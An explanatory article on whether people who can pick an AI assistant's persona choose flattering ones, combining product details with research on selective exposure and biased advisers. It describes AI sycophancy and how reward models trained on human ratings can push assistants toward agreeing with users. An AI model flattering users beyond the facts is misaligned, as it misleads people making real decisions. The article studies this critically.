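# Do people who can choose an AI assistant's personality choose the one that flatters them?

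## Persona settings and the question they raise

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Meta AI. Most of these companies now let users choose whether the assistant talks to them formally or casually, gently or bluntly. Users usually do this by selecting a persona, a preset that determines the style of the assistant's answers. Users who don't select one get the default.

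Researchers who study news and politics have long asked whether people who can choose freely among newspapers, channels and websites pick the ones that agree with them. Persona menus raise the same question about AI assistants. Someone who wants an opinion on a business plan or a family quarrel could choose an assistant that tends to approve or one that tends to object. It is not obvious which most people would choose, or how much the choice would matter.

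### What users can choose today

ChatGPT has the best-documented menu. In December 2025 its main control, "Base style and tone", offered seven presets besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*. OpenAI had added Professional, Candid and Quirky the month before. On 19 December it announced four more controls, which it calls characteristics, for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can set each one to More, Default or Less. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) attributes the change to an outcry over GPT-5, which many users found less friendly than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Users had also complained that year that ChatGPT was sucking up to them, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI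 will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March 2026, according to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, Komando (2026) found the other six presets and all four characteristics still in place that October.

OpenAI describes its Friendly preset as warm and chatty and recommends it to people who want "a conversational sounding board". Candid is direct and encouraging, Efficient is concise and plain, and Cynical is sarcastic and dry. Professional writes formal prose, and Quirky uses jokes and unexpected metaphors. None has a label like "agreeable", and even Candid, the blunt option, is meant to be supportive. OpenAI recommends it when the user wants plain speaking from someone "still rooting for you". OpenAI calls the default "clear and neutral". Komando disagrees, complaining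 that the default reply to a question about a plan opens with a compliment, and recommends Candid with every characteristic set to Less.

A new preset applies to all of a user's chats, including old ones, until the user changes it. But if the user asks for an email, a résumé or a piece of code, ChatGPT follows the instructions for that item instead of the persona. Saved memories and custom instructions (standing requests that the user writes in their own words) can also weaken or override a preset. A user who wants agreement can ask for it in custom instructions, even if no preset offers it.

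Google relies more on written instructions. Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* describes Gems, customised versions of Gemini that are either ready-made or written by users. In Google's office software, users can also leave standing instructions about tone (Google, *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*). Google may add a more direct control. Pal (2026), in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds*, reported in July that Google was testing settings for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's voice. The evidence then was code in the Android app, and Google had given no release date, according to Park (2026), in *Google Is Building Voice Customization Controls Into Gemini*.

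Coursera, an online course provider, lists formal, concise and explanatory presets for Claude, plus styles that users define. Its comparison still includes Nerdy under ChatGPT, so the Claude entry may be out of date too. The three presets concern the length and form of an answer, so they would differ little for a person looking for either comfort or criticism.

Grok is at the other extreme. *Grok and @grok on X*, a January 2026 review for parents by the US non-profit Common Sense Media, lists conspiracy, unhinged, argumentative, romantic, sexy and therapist modes, as well as companion characters with their own personalities. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also lists "therapist", "unhinged" and "sexy" among the personalities for Grok's voice. Common Sense Media found that the modes alter Grok's "behavior, tone, and content boundaries", which goes well beyond manner.

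Microsoft came closest to marketing disagreement as a feature. In October 2025 it announced a Copilot conversation style called Real Talk that "challenges assumptions with care". The style reached users in January 2026, but Microsoft had removed it by early March, when Windows Latest (2026) reported that all existing Real Talk conversations had been archived. Microsoft said that the mode had always been an experiment, that it had shown what people look for "when they want more than simple validation from AI", and that the company would apply the lessons across Copilot. The statement included no usage figures, so the closure is poor evidence of whether users liked being challenged.

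There is less to report about Meta. *Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA*, a June 2026 guide from the Spanish news site El Plural, includes Meta AI among eight assistants whose answers users can adapt. It says that some of the eight have permanent settings, while others work better with instructions or carefully written prompts.

### Tone and substance

OpenAI says that a new persona changes only how the assistant communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. Technology writers have repeated this claim in a stronger form. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* says the presets don't affect accuracy, and Komando agrees, though neither describes a test.

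The official statement covers less than it seems to, because an assistant can keep all its abilities and still mention different things under different presets. OpenAI tells users to expect "clear callouts of risks, gaps, and trade-offs" from Candid. If a Candid user and a user of another preset ask about the same plan, and only the Candid user hears about the risks, they have received different advice. But OpenAI also tells users to expect trade-offs and likely outcomes from Friendly, so the intended difference between Candid and Friendly may be small.

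OpenAI's own sample answers mostly support the modest reading. In one prompt, a person whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. Friendly, Professional and Candid all reply that they probably are, and Efficient replies that an hour's silence isn't enough to conclude anything. The verdict hardly changes between presets, although the phrasing varies a good deal. TechRadar ran a similar trial with a remark about Christmas being days away. Even the Professional preset, with warmth and enthusiasm turned down, consoled anyone who felt disorganised.

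One small exception is in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, which shows a request for job interview tips answered with more and with less warmth. The warm version opens with "You've got this" and recommends preparing a few strong stories, practicing out loud and being curious about the team. The cooler version adds two useful tips, to research the company and to confirm the logistics. This is a single example on a help page, and OpenAI chose it to show tone. None of the published samples shows a user defending an opinion or proposing something rash, the situations where a difference in substance would do the most harm.

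### Terms

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user more than the facts or merits warrant. An assistant that calls a clumsy short story ready for publication is sycophantic. Warmth is a friendly tone, which can in principle change without affecting what the assistant says is true or wise. An assistant could be warm and honest about the same story by saying "I can see how much work went into this, and it isn't ready yet", or cold and sycophantic by saying "Good. Change nothing." A user who chooses a warmer setting may therefore want kindness but not false praise.

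Experiments often use three types of assistant: an agreeable one that affirms the user's view, a neutral one that lays out perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one that questions the user's view. Suppose a user writes that their sister has left the care of their father entirely to them, and that they have decided to stop speaking to her. The agreeable assistant might answer, "You have carried this alone, and cutting her off is a reasonable way to protect yourself." The neutral one might say, "Some people in your position feel relief after breaking contact, while others find that it makes the care harder to share later." The challenging one might say, "Have you told her plainly what you need? You may be punishing her for refusing something you never asked for." All three could be courteous, but they would give the user different ideas about how to deal with their family.

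The remaining terms come from research on media. Selective exposure is choosing information because it fits what one already believes or wants to believe, as when a supporter of a new football stadium reads columnists who favour it. To measure this, researchers typically offer people a set of articles, half on each side, and count what they pick. The measured preference for agreeing over disagreeing information is called the congeniality bias. The stadium's supporters show it if they choose six favourable articles for every four critical ones. Selective avoidance is steering away from disagreeing information. People can show selective exposure without selective avoidance, as when a supporter enjoys favourable columnists but still reads a critical one they come across.

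An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet almost only views like their own, largely because of their own choices and ties. The stadium's supporter is in one if their friends, group chats and favourite podcasts all back the project. A filter bubble is a similar narrowing produced by an algorithm rather than by the user's deliberate choice, for example when a video site fills the supporter's feed with favourable clips after a single click. Assistants can combine the two, because a user can deliberately choose Friendly from a menu, but something in saved memory can also make the assistant more supportive without the user choosing it. Sorting is the separation of users into groups that rely on different sources or personas, which would happen if supporters of the stadium settled on one persona and opponents on another.

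Studies in this field often report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose people rate an agreeable assistant 5.0 out of 7 on average and a challenging one 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, or 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If ratings are normally distributed and we draw one at random from each group, the one from the group with the higher average will be larger about 56% of the time at d = 0.2 and about 64% at d = 0.5, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. An effect can therefore be real and still tell us little about what a particular person will do.

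### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

Training can make an assistant flatter people even if no one intends it. After a model has learned to produce text, developers commonly refine it with human judgements, which they collect by asking raters to pick the better of two answers or by giving users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and scores new answers, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that score well. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the person judging them, and people prefer that one 55 times in 100. The reward model will learn to score agreement slightly higher. Further training then pushes the assistant towards the highest-scoring answer, which, between otherwise equal answers, is always the one that agrees. A slight preference among raters can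 therefore lead the assistant to agree far more often than 55 times in 100, unless developers counteract it, for example with raters who check the facts or a penalty for unearned praise.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless case of a reward that had wider effects than planned. The company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy persona had scored answers containing those words above comparable answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy persona was on, but mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. The reward judged playfulness rather than user approval, so the case doesn't prove that ratings produce flattery. But what a company teaches one persona can spread to the others, so a blunt preset could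 pick up the habits of a warm one.

### Four conditions

The worry about persona choice is that people will choose assistants that tell them what they want to hear, and will think or act worse as a result. Four conditions must hold for that to happen, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The options differ in substance and not only in tone | Comparisons of answers to identical questions under different personas, scored for accuracy and for how often each one endorses a bad idea |
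| Users pick the comforting option | Laboratory experiments on choosing articles, records of real media use, experiments on choosing between assistants, companies' usage data |
| The choice lasts and covers questions that matter | Records that follow the same users over weeks or months and show what they ask about |
| The choice changes beliefs or conduct | Experiments that assign assistants at random and then measure opinions, decisions or behaviour |

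If Friendly and Candid give the same verdict on a rash plan, which one people prefer doesn't matter for this question. To find out whether their verdicts differ, researchers need to give both settings large sets of identical questions, including some where the honest answer is unwelcome, rather than rely on sample answers from a help page.

The evidence on what users pick is the most plentiful, because it draws on decades of research on news, but it is also the most indirect. Readers usually know a newspaper's leanings before they open it, whereas users who see "Friendly" on a menu know much less about what the assistant will say about their marriage or politics. They may also choose it for company, or because the default feels stiff. Experiments that offer an agreeable and a challenging assistant side by side are more direct, but their participants know they have a choice, and many real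 users may never open the menu.

A ChatGPT preset stays on until the user changes it, which adds to the worry about flattery. But the user may spend that time asking about recipes and spreadsheets, and may use a second assistant for anything serious. A single choice in a laboratory cannot show whether people do either.

The most informative way to study the effects of an assistant's personality would be to let some participants choose it and randomly assign the rest. People who choose an agreeable assistant probably already differ from people who choose a challenging one, so comparing those two groups is not enough. Random assignment removes that problem, but it means some people get the agreeable assistant who would never have picked it.

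Because all four conditions must hold together, moderate fractions at each step can multiply to a small one. Suppose the options do differ in substance, a fifth of users choose the comforting one, half of those rely on it for serious questions, and it changes an important decision for one in ten of that half. That comes to 1% of all users. These fractions are invented, but OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and 1% of that is 12 million people.

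## Why people might choose agreeable sources, and why they might not

The oldest explanation is that disagreement is unpleasant. In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their beliefs conflict or when a belief conflicts with something they have done. He argued that they try to reduce this discomfort and avoid information that would add to it. Someone who has just bought a car and then reads that the model often breaks down can sell the car, but it is less expensive to decide that the article is wrong or to look for reviews that praise the model.

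Festinger expected people's preference for agreement to depend on how much dissonance they feel. People who feel little dissonance have little reason to prefer one source over another, while those who feel a great deal may even look for opposing information, because changing their mind has become the easiest way to reduce it. If this is right, a user who resigned yesterday should want an agreeable assistant more than a user who is still deciding whether to resign. A user with a simple factual question, such as how long to boil an egg, should have no preference.

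### Feeling right and being right

Psychologists now usually describe two competing motives. Defence motivation is the wish to protect what one already believes, and accuracy motivation is the wish to reach the correct conclusion. A user who has put their savings into a friend's company may want to hear that the investment was wise. If the friend then asks for more money, the user has a good reason to want the truth.

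*When freedom of choice leads to bias*, a study of health information, separates the wish to defend an opinion from the wish to keep a good view of one's own health. An agreeable answer usually satisfies both, but someone who is convinced that a headache is a tumour can't be reassured without being contradicted. A student who thinks their essay is worthless is in a similar position. Dissonance theory suggests that the student will look for an assistant that shares this low opinion, while common sense suggests that they would rather hear some praise. We can't learn much about users like these from experiments in which the agreeable assistant always affirms the user's view.

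### Not wanting to know

People sometimes turn down information even when it is free, according to evidence collected in *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017). Standard economics implies that almost nobody should, because it holds that information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. In one experiment, researchers offered participants tests for two herpes viruses. 5% gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the milder virus, and 16% did so for the one they feared more. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Of that group, 23% said they were afraid of it, which is about 4% of everyone tested. In both studies, most people wanted to know their results.

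Golman and colleagues count avoidance as active only if people know that the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free. A user who picks Friendly for its chattiness, without knowing that Candid might have mentioned a risk, isn't actively avoiding that information. A clearer menu could help that user, but it wouldn't help someone who knows about the risk and doesn't want to hear about it.

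People who choose a challenging assistant may not listen to it. Golman and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group thought less of the study that contradicted its view, and the two groups ended up further apart than they had started.

Choosing comfort can also be reasonable. An anxious student may do worse in an exam after a bad result on a practice test, and investors who don't look at their portfolios when the market falls are less likely to sell in a panic. Golman and colleagues add that the people who would gain most from feedback are often the most likely to avoid it. If a blunt assistant drives those people away, they don't benefit from its better advice. Suppose a blunt assistant gives good advice 90% of the time and its user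 follows 40% of its advice, good or bad, while an encouraging one gives good advice 80% of the time and its user follows 60%. The encouraging assistant's user acts on good advice in 48% of cases, against 36% for the blunt assistant's user, but also acts on bad advice in 12% of cases, against 4%. With these invented numbers, the blunt assistant would still be the better choice if acting on bad advice did more than one and a half times as much harm as acting on good advice did good.

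This is mostly an argument for warmth, which doesn't require false praise. It is harder to argue that sycophancy itself helps, though some MIT researchers have asked when it can.

### When a like-minded adviser is more useful

Choosing an agreeable source can be sensible even for someone who cares only about being right. The political scientist Randall Calvert made this argument in 1985, and Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, developed it for advisers who give only coarse advice, such as yes or no. Advice is useful only if it could change a decision, and people with strong views need strong evidence to change their minds. An objection from someone who usually approves is much stronger evidence than one from someone who objects to nearly everything. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that a leader should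 take notice when a general who likes invasions advises against one.

For example, a cook thinks there is an 80% chance that her plan for a café is good. Before she opens the café or drops the plan, she can consult one of two advisers, who will either approve or object. The supporter approves all good plans and half of the bad ones, while the critic objects to all bad plans and half of the good ones. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) uses the same set-up, with coloured balls instead of cafés.

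| Adviser | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | What the cook should do | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Open | 80% |
| Supporter | Approves | Approves half the time | Open unless the supporter objects | 90% |
| Critic | Objects half the time | Objects | Open, whatever the critic says | 80% |

The supporter objects only to bad plans, so if it objects, the cook should drop the plan. This will happen 10% of the time (half of 20%), and each time it saves her from a mistake. An objection from the critic tells her less. There is a 40% chance that the plan is good and the critic objects anyway, and a 20% chance that the plan is bad and the critic objects:

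probability that the plan is good after the critic objects = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 67%

She should still open the café. She should also open it if the critic approves, so consulting the critic can't change her decision.

The supporter is useful only because it sometimes objects. If it approved 95% of bad plans, she would make the right decision 81% of the time, barely better than with no advice. If it approved everything, it would be worthless. Montanari and Nunnari show that the critic is the better choice when

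share of good plans the critic rejects < (1 − p) / p × share of bad plans the supporter approves

where p is the cook's initial confidence in the plan. With p = 0.8, (1 − p) / p is 0.25. To beat the original supporter, the critic must reject fewer than 12.5% of good plans. To beat the one that approves 95% of bad plans, it must reject fewer than about 24%. So the argument for a like-minded adviser gets weaker as the adviser gets more sycophantic.

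The example also treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If opening a bad café would do the cook more than four times as much harm as giving up a good one, she wouldn't open it without advice, and the critic would be the better adviser. In both cases, the better adviser is the one who leans towards what she would do without advice.

*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) points out that the result also changes if the advisers never mislead her but sometimes keep quiet. Suppose the supporter identifies 70% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, the critic identifies 30% of good plans and 70% of bad ones, and both otherwise say nothing. The cook opens the café unless she hears that the plan is bad. She is then right 94% of the time with the critic and 86% with the supporter. This version is probably closer to the choice between presets, since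 OpenAI promises that Candid will point out risks. If a gentler preset leaves some of those risks out, a confident user who wants the truth should choose Candid.

People can end up further apart even when each chooses an adviser sensibly. Suppose the cook's brother thinks the plan has only a 20% chance of being good, and he consults the original critic for the same reason she consults the original supporter. Half the time, whether or not the plan is good, the supporter will approve and the critic will object. Her confidence then rises from 80% to 89%, and his falls from 20% to 11%. Suen argues that a preference for like-minded advisers can polarise opinion in this way, and that the bias can become permanent if information takes money or effort to get.

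### Trust and pleasure

The cook knew how often each adviser was wrong, but most users have to guess. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, argue that people judge a source partly by whether it fits what they already believe. This is reasonable. A thermometer that shows 30°C on a snowy day is probably broken. Suppose a user is 80% sure of something and thinks an assistant is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 70% of the time). The chance that the assistant is excellent rises from 50% to 56% if it agrees with the user and falls to 34% if it disagrees.

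A company that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to make its product agree with customers. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) gives a formula for how often a mediocre source would go against its own evidence to do this if customers never learned the truth. With the numbers above, when its evidence pointed away from the answer the user expects, the source would still give that answer 47% of the time. This slant shrinks as customers become more likely to learn the truth, and disappears if they are certain to. An assistant should therefore gain less trust by agreeing with users about code, which they can test, than about a family quarrel.

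Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, start from a simpler assumption, that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed. They also assume that readers dislike blatant slant. Their model of a reader's satisfaction is

satisfaction = value of the news − a × (slant)² − c × (report − belief)² − price

where a is how much the reader dislikes slant and c is how much they dislike contradiction. Suppose a user would give their own short story 9 out of 10, and a fair score is 5. If a and c are equal, the score that pleases the user most is 7. The model therefore predicts a demand for moderate flattery. That fits the complaints of 2025, when users objected both to a ChatGPT that sucked up to them and to a less friendly replacement, although these may have been different people.

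A news report can be accurate and still slanted. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine two accurate reports of a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, one headlined "Recession Fears Grow" and the other "Turnaround in Sight". The reports select different details and quote different experts. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, competition doesn't remove slant. If all readers share a belief, a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. If readers disagree, the newspapers move towards opposite extremes, though someone who reads both can still get a balanced picture because the slants tend to cancel out.

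### Testing the explanations

It is hard to tell from people's everyday reading whether they want accuracy or confirmation, because a reader who trusts like-minded newspapers buys the same ones as a reader who enjoys their slant. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, separated these motives in experiments with over 7,000 Americans who had voted for Biden or Trump. They showed participants two findings from an official report, one favourable to each party, and told them that the *Boston Herald* had published either both findings or only one. They then offered participants a newsletter of the newspaper's articles.

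When the paper had left out the finding that favoured the Democrats, sign-ups fell by 8.6 percentage points among Biden voters, from 18.1%, and hardly changed among Trump voters. When it had left out the finding that favoured the Republicans, sign-ups fell by 5.2 points among Trump voters, from 19.1%. The 2.6-point fall among Biden voters could have been chance. People who wanted only accuracy would have disliked both kinds of slant, and people who wanted only confirmation would have signed up more when the slant favoured them. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives matter about equally. Few participants gave reasons like Suen's, though people may not be able to explain a motive of that kind. If users treat personas the same way, they will avoid one that argues against them more than they seek out one that flatters them.

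Some of the preference for agreement may have nothing to do with feelings. Charness and colleagues paid 344 people to guess whether a ball was orange or green, after consulting one of two computerised advisers with opposite biases. Participants chose the more useful adviser 64% of the time when the biased advisers gave false reports and 52% when they withheld information. This rose to 89% when one adviser was plainly better. About as many people consistently chose the adviser biased towards the more likely colour as consistently chose the best one. Participants had little reason to be emotionally attached to either colour, especially as the odds changed from round to round. The researchers concluded that many people match the adviser to their belief and think this is a good strategy.

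People can also be too willing to choose a contrary adviser. In an experiment by Montanari and Nunnari, 201 Americans chose between advisers when one colour was 80% likely. When the advisers were equally reliable, participants chose the like-minded one in 70% of decisions. When the contrary adviser made fewer false reports, that share fell to 24%, even though the like-minded adviser was still more useful. Users might therefore accept a challenging persona if they thought it was more reliable. They currently have little reason to think so, because OpenAI presents its personas as differing only in how they communicate.

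### How choosing a persona differs from choosing a newspaper

People often choose a newspaper for its politics, but they use a single AI persona for recipes, code and quarrels. Someone who wants comfort in one conversation out of twenty and short answers in the rest will probably choose Efficient. This should weaken sorting, because most people will choose a persona for reasons unrelated to agreement. Someone could also choose Friendly because they like how it talks about cooking, and then get marriage advice from it.

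A persona also stays on until the user changes it, which should strengthen sorting. In experiments, people on average prefer agreeable articles only modestly, and a reader with that preference will still read plenty of critical ones. A user with the same preference who has to pick one persona may pick the agreeable one and then get it every time.

A newspaper writes for thousands of people and rarely comments on a reader's family, while an assistant can respond to one person's beliefs, often after hearing only that person's side of the story. Users therefore have more to defend, and the assistant's answers are harder to check. Responding to people individually also changes what companies can offer. In the models that Gentzkow and colleagues survey, the owner of a single newspaper often stays near the centre to keep readers on both sides, but an owner with two newspapers gives each side the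 slant it prefers. A company that offers several personas is in a similar position to the owner with two newspapers.

Conversation should weaken people's tendency to choose sources that agree with them. Suen's argument depends on advice being coarse, but an assistant can do much more than approve or object. The cook could ask the critic what is wrong with her plan. If it replied that the rent was more than her likely sales, she could check this herself and would then have much less reason to prefer the supporter. A user can also tell an agreeable assistant to be blunt mid-conversation, which is easier than finding another newspaper. But this only helps people who suspect that they are missing something.

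Finally, people with opposing views can all get agreement from an AI assistant without choosing different sources. A newspaper can't support a new stadium for one reader and oppose it for another, so readers who want agreement have to buy different papers. An agreeable assistant can tell both the stadium's supporters and its opponents that they are right. If both groups chose the same persona, a study that recorded only their choices would show no difference between them.

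## Laboratory experiments on choosing congenial information

In the standard experiment on selective exposure, a participant states an opinion, makes a decision or reports a habit, such as smoking. The researcher then offers titles or short summaries of articles on the same subject, most often two that support the participant and two that don't, and counts how many of each the participant chooses. Some researchers instead ask participants to rate or rank the articles, or time how long they read them.

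In a 1961 experiment, one of the first of this kind, mothers said whether they thought genes or upbringing mattered more in child development, and then chose between two speeches. Most wanted to hear the one that supported their view. In a later German experiment, participants decided whether to extend a store manager's contract, and then chose what else to read about the case.

### A disputed preference

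Festinger's theory made these experiments popular, but when Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965, they found that laboratory experiments contradicted the predicted preference about as often as they confirmed it. In *Selective Exposure to Information*, Sears and Freedman (1967) again doubted that people have a general psychological tendency to prefer supportive information. Their own experiments supported this doubt. In one from 1965, people who favoured convicting a defendant strongly preferred new information that contradicted them (d = −1.00), while people who favoured acquittal had almost no preference (d = 0.06).

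Freedman and Sears accepted that audiences mostly hear their own side, but thought this happened largely without anyone choosing it. They called this de facto selectivity. Rich voters may hear more Republican messages than Democratic ones because their friends and neighbours are often Republicans. Something similar could happen with AI assistants. If a company's default persona flatters people, its users will get plenty of flattery even if none of them would have chosen that persona.

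Two reviews in the mid-1980s gave Festinger more support. They covered about twice as many reports and concluded that people do prefer congenial information under some conditions, such as when they are strongly committed to their view. None of these reviews estimated the average size of the preference.

### The 2009 meta-analysis

The meta-analysis *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) statistically combined the results of 91 studies from 67 reports. The researchers divided these studies into 300 groups, with just under 8,000 participants in total. On average, people preferred information that agreed with their views (d = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39). A second method, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, gave 0.38.

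Results varied across the groups far more than chance would explain, ranging at least from −1.50 to 3.32. University students made up 84% of the groups and high school students another 12%, and the median study dated from 1981. In the 13 groups that included other adults, the average was 0.66. Hart and colleagues suggest that older people have more settled views and more practice at choosing what to read. If so, 0.36 may be too low for the general public, though 13 groups are not many.

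### How large is 0.36?

There are at least two ways to picture this number, and they answer different questions. One compares random draws. If participants rate how much they would like to read each article, and the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly drawn rating of an agreeing article will beat one of a disagreeing article about 60 times in 100:

probability = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.36 / 1.41) = 60%

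Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above the average.

The other way uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. To convert either into d, Hart and colleagues divided its natural logarithm by 1.81. Running the conversion backwards gives

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × 0.36) = 1.92

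If people must choose one of two articles, odds of 1.92 to 1 mean that they choose the one that agrees with them 66% of the time (1.92 / 2.92). Albarracín gave the Illinois News Bureau a similar figure, saying that people are willing to seek out the other side "one out of three times, or close to that".

The 60% figure compares two ratings that both vary from person to person. The 66% figure is how often people lean towards the article that agrees with them, and it depends on only one varying quantity, how far each person leans towards one article over the other. The same d gives a more lopsided result when there is one source of variation instead of two.

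Hart and colleagues say the odds ratio of 1.92 means that people are almost two times more likely to select agreeing information. This is true if people can take only one article. If they can take as many as they like, and half of them take the disagreeing one, an odds ratio of 1.92 means 66% take the agreeing one, which is only 1.3 times as many. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* restates the result as 1.92 supporting pieces of information for every opposing one, which has the same problem.

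Both percentages are averages, so they don't measure the share of people who are biased. An average of about 66% could arise because everyone chose the agreeing article two times in three, or because a third of people always chose it and the rest chose at random.

### Could the published studies exaggerate?

Journals are more likely to publish striking results, so a summary of published studies can overstate an effect. Hart and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as a shortage of small studies with small effects, and found none. The seven groups from dissertations and theses showed a much larger preference (d = 1.00) than the groups from journals (0.35), the opposite of what publication bias would normally produce. The eight groups from other unpublished work averaged 0.28. Hart and colleagues think editors may have been willing to publish null results because the preference was so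 controversial.

Publication bias may have inflated the 0.36 estimate. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology* (2022), a survey of more than 68,000 meta-analyses, estimates the average bias in psychology at d = 0.13. Subtracting this from 0.36 leaves 0.23, which would mean that people choosing between two articles pick the agreeing one about 60% of the time instead of 66%. This adjustment is rough because an average across psychology may not apply to a literature with such an unusual history.

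Statistical corrections may not settle the matter either. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) compares meta-analyses on 15 psychological topics with replications that several laboratories planned in advance. The meta-analyses gave inflated estimates, and three standard corrections did little to fix this. Research on selective exposure needs a large replication of that kind, preferably with adults who aren't students. Hart and colleagues' search for studies ended in February 2008, before most people got their news from social media and long before anyone could choose a chatbot's personality.

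### When people want the other side

Results vary widely around this average, depending on the situation. The table gives results from experiments that compared different levels of the same factor, so the gaps are less likely to come from other differences between studies. The last column converts each d into choices between one agreeing and one disagreeing article.

| Factor | Level | d | Agreeing choices per 100 |
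|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for the task | Agreeing information more useful | 0.54 | 73 |
| | Equally useful | 0.19 | 59 |
| | Disagreeing information more useful | −0.39 | 33 |
| Commitment to the view | High | 0.43 | 69 |
| | Low | 0.15 | 57 |
| Confidence in the view | Low | 0.53 | 72 |
| | High | 0.19 | 59 |
| Link to personal values | Strong | 0.80 | 81 |
| | Weak | 0.33 | 65 |
| Closed-mindedness | High | 0.69 | 78 |
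| | Low | 0.11 | 55 |

Usefulness was the only factor here that reversed the preference. Participants who expected to debate an issue chose more of the opposing side's arguments, because they would have to answer them, while those who expected to write an essay defending their own view chose more supporting material. The reversal is large but is based on only 11 groups. A user rehearsing for a hostile interview may therefore want a challenging assistant, even if they would prefer an agreeable one afterward.

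In the meta-analysis, less confident people had a stronger preference for agreement. This fits poorly with Suen's idea that people choose like-minded advisers because their advice is more informative. The cook who was 80% sure of her café had good reason to consult the supporter, but someone who was only 50% sure would have had no reason to prefer either adviser. The result fits better with a wish to avoid arguments one can't answer. The evidence is mixed, though. Hart and colleagues counted anxiety, mood and false feedback about people's abilities as measures of confidence, and in two experiments from 2002 the more confident participants had the stronger preference.

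Festinger's theory also implies that people who can no longer change a decision should want more reassurance than people who still can, but the evidence did not support this. Hart and colleagues found almost no difference with one method (0.36 and 0.37). With the other, the preference for congenial information was stronger when people could still change their minds (0.47 against 0.32). A user who is still deciding whether to resign may want approval at least as much as one who has already resigned.

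The average also varied by subject: 0.48 for religion and values, 0.46 for politics, 0.36 for personal development and health, and 0.20 for business decisions. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* found that people who faced a threat to their health favoured reassuring information, and tentatively suggests that this preference can outweigh the wish to defend one's own opinion.

Together, the factors that Hart and colleagues linked to defence or accuracy motivation explained only about a fifth of the variation between groups. Knowing that a person is committed, unsure and closed-minded would improve a guess about what they will choose, but not by much.

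### Labels that people already know

In most of these experiments, the title or summary told participants which side an article was on. In *Red Media, Blue Media*, Iyengar and Hahn tested the effect of making the news organisation's name the only clue. In spring 2006 they showed 1,023 registered American voters sets of four current headlines and asked which story they would like to read, with "can't say" as an option. For about three-quarters of the participants, each headline carried the logo of Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC, assigned at random. The others saw the same headlines without logos.

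The logos had a large effect on which stories people chose. Republicans picked a story with a CNN or NPR logo only about 10% of the time, whereas each logo would have averaged at most 25% if logos had no effect. They chose the same stories more often when the stories carried the Fox logo. Democrats avoided Fox about as strongly as Republicans avoided CNN and NPR, but had no clear favourite among the other three.

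The division was widest for politics, the Iraq war and race relations, but it also appeared for crime, sport and travel. The Fox logo nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans chose travel and sports stories. A wish to defend conservative views does not easily explain the choice of travel stories. Iyengar and Hahn suggest that choosing a source can become a habit that people follow whatever the subject. Republicans may also have believed that Fox was more reliable about everything, which would produce the same choices.

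Persona names may not inspire the same loyalty, at least at first. Voters in 2006 had known these four organisations for years, but a new user has no history with Friendly or Candid.

### Seeking agreement without avoiding disagreement

The standard experiment can't easily separate avoiding opposing views from preferring supporting ones, because someone who picks two agreeing articles from a list of four has also passed over two disagreeing ones. Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, used real news stories, which often contain both supporting and opposing material.

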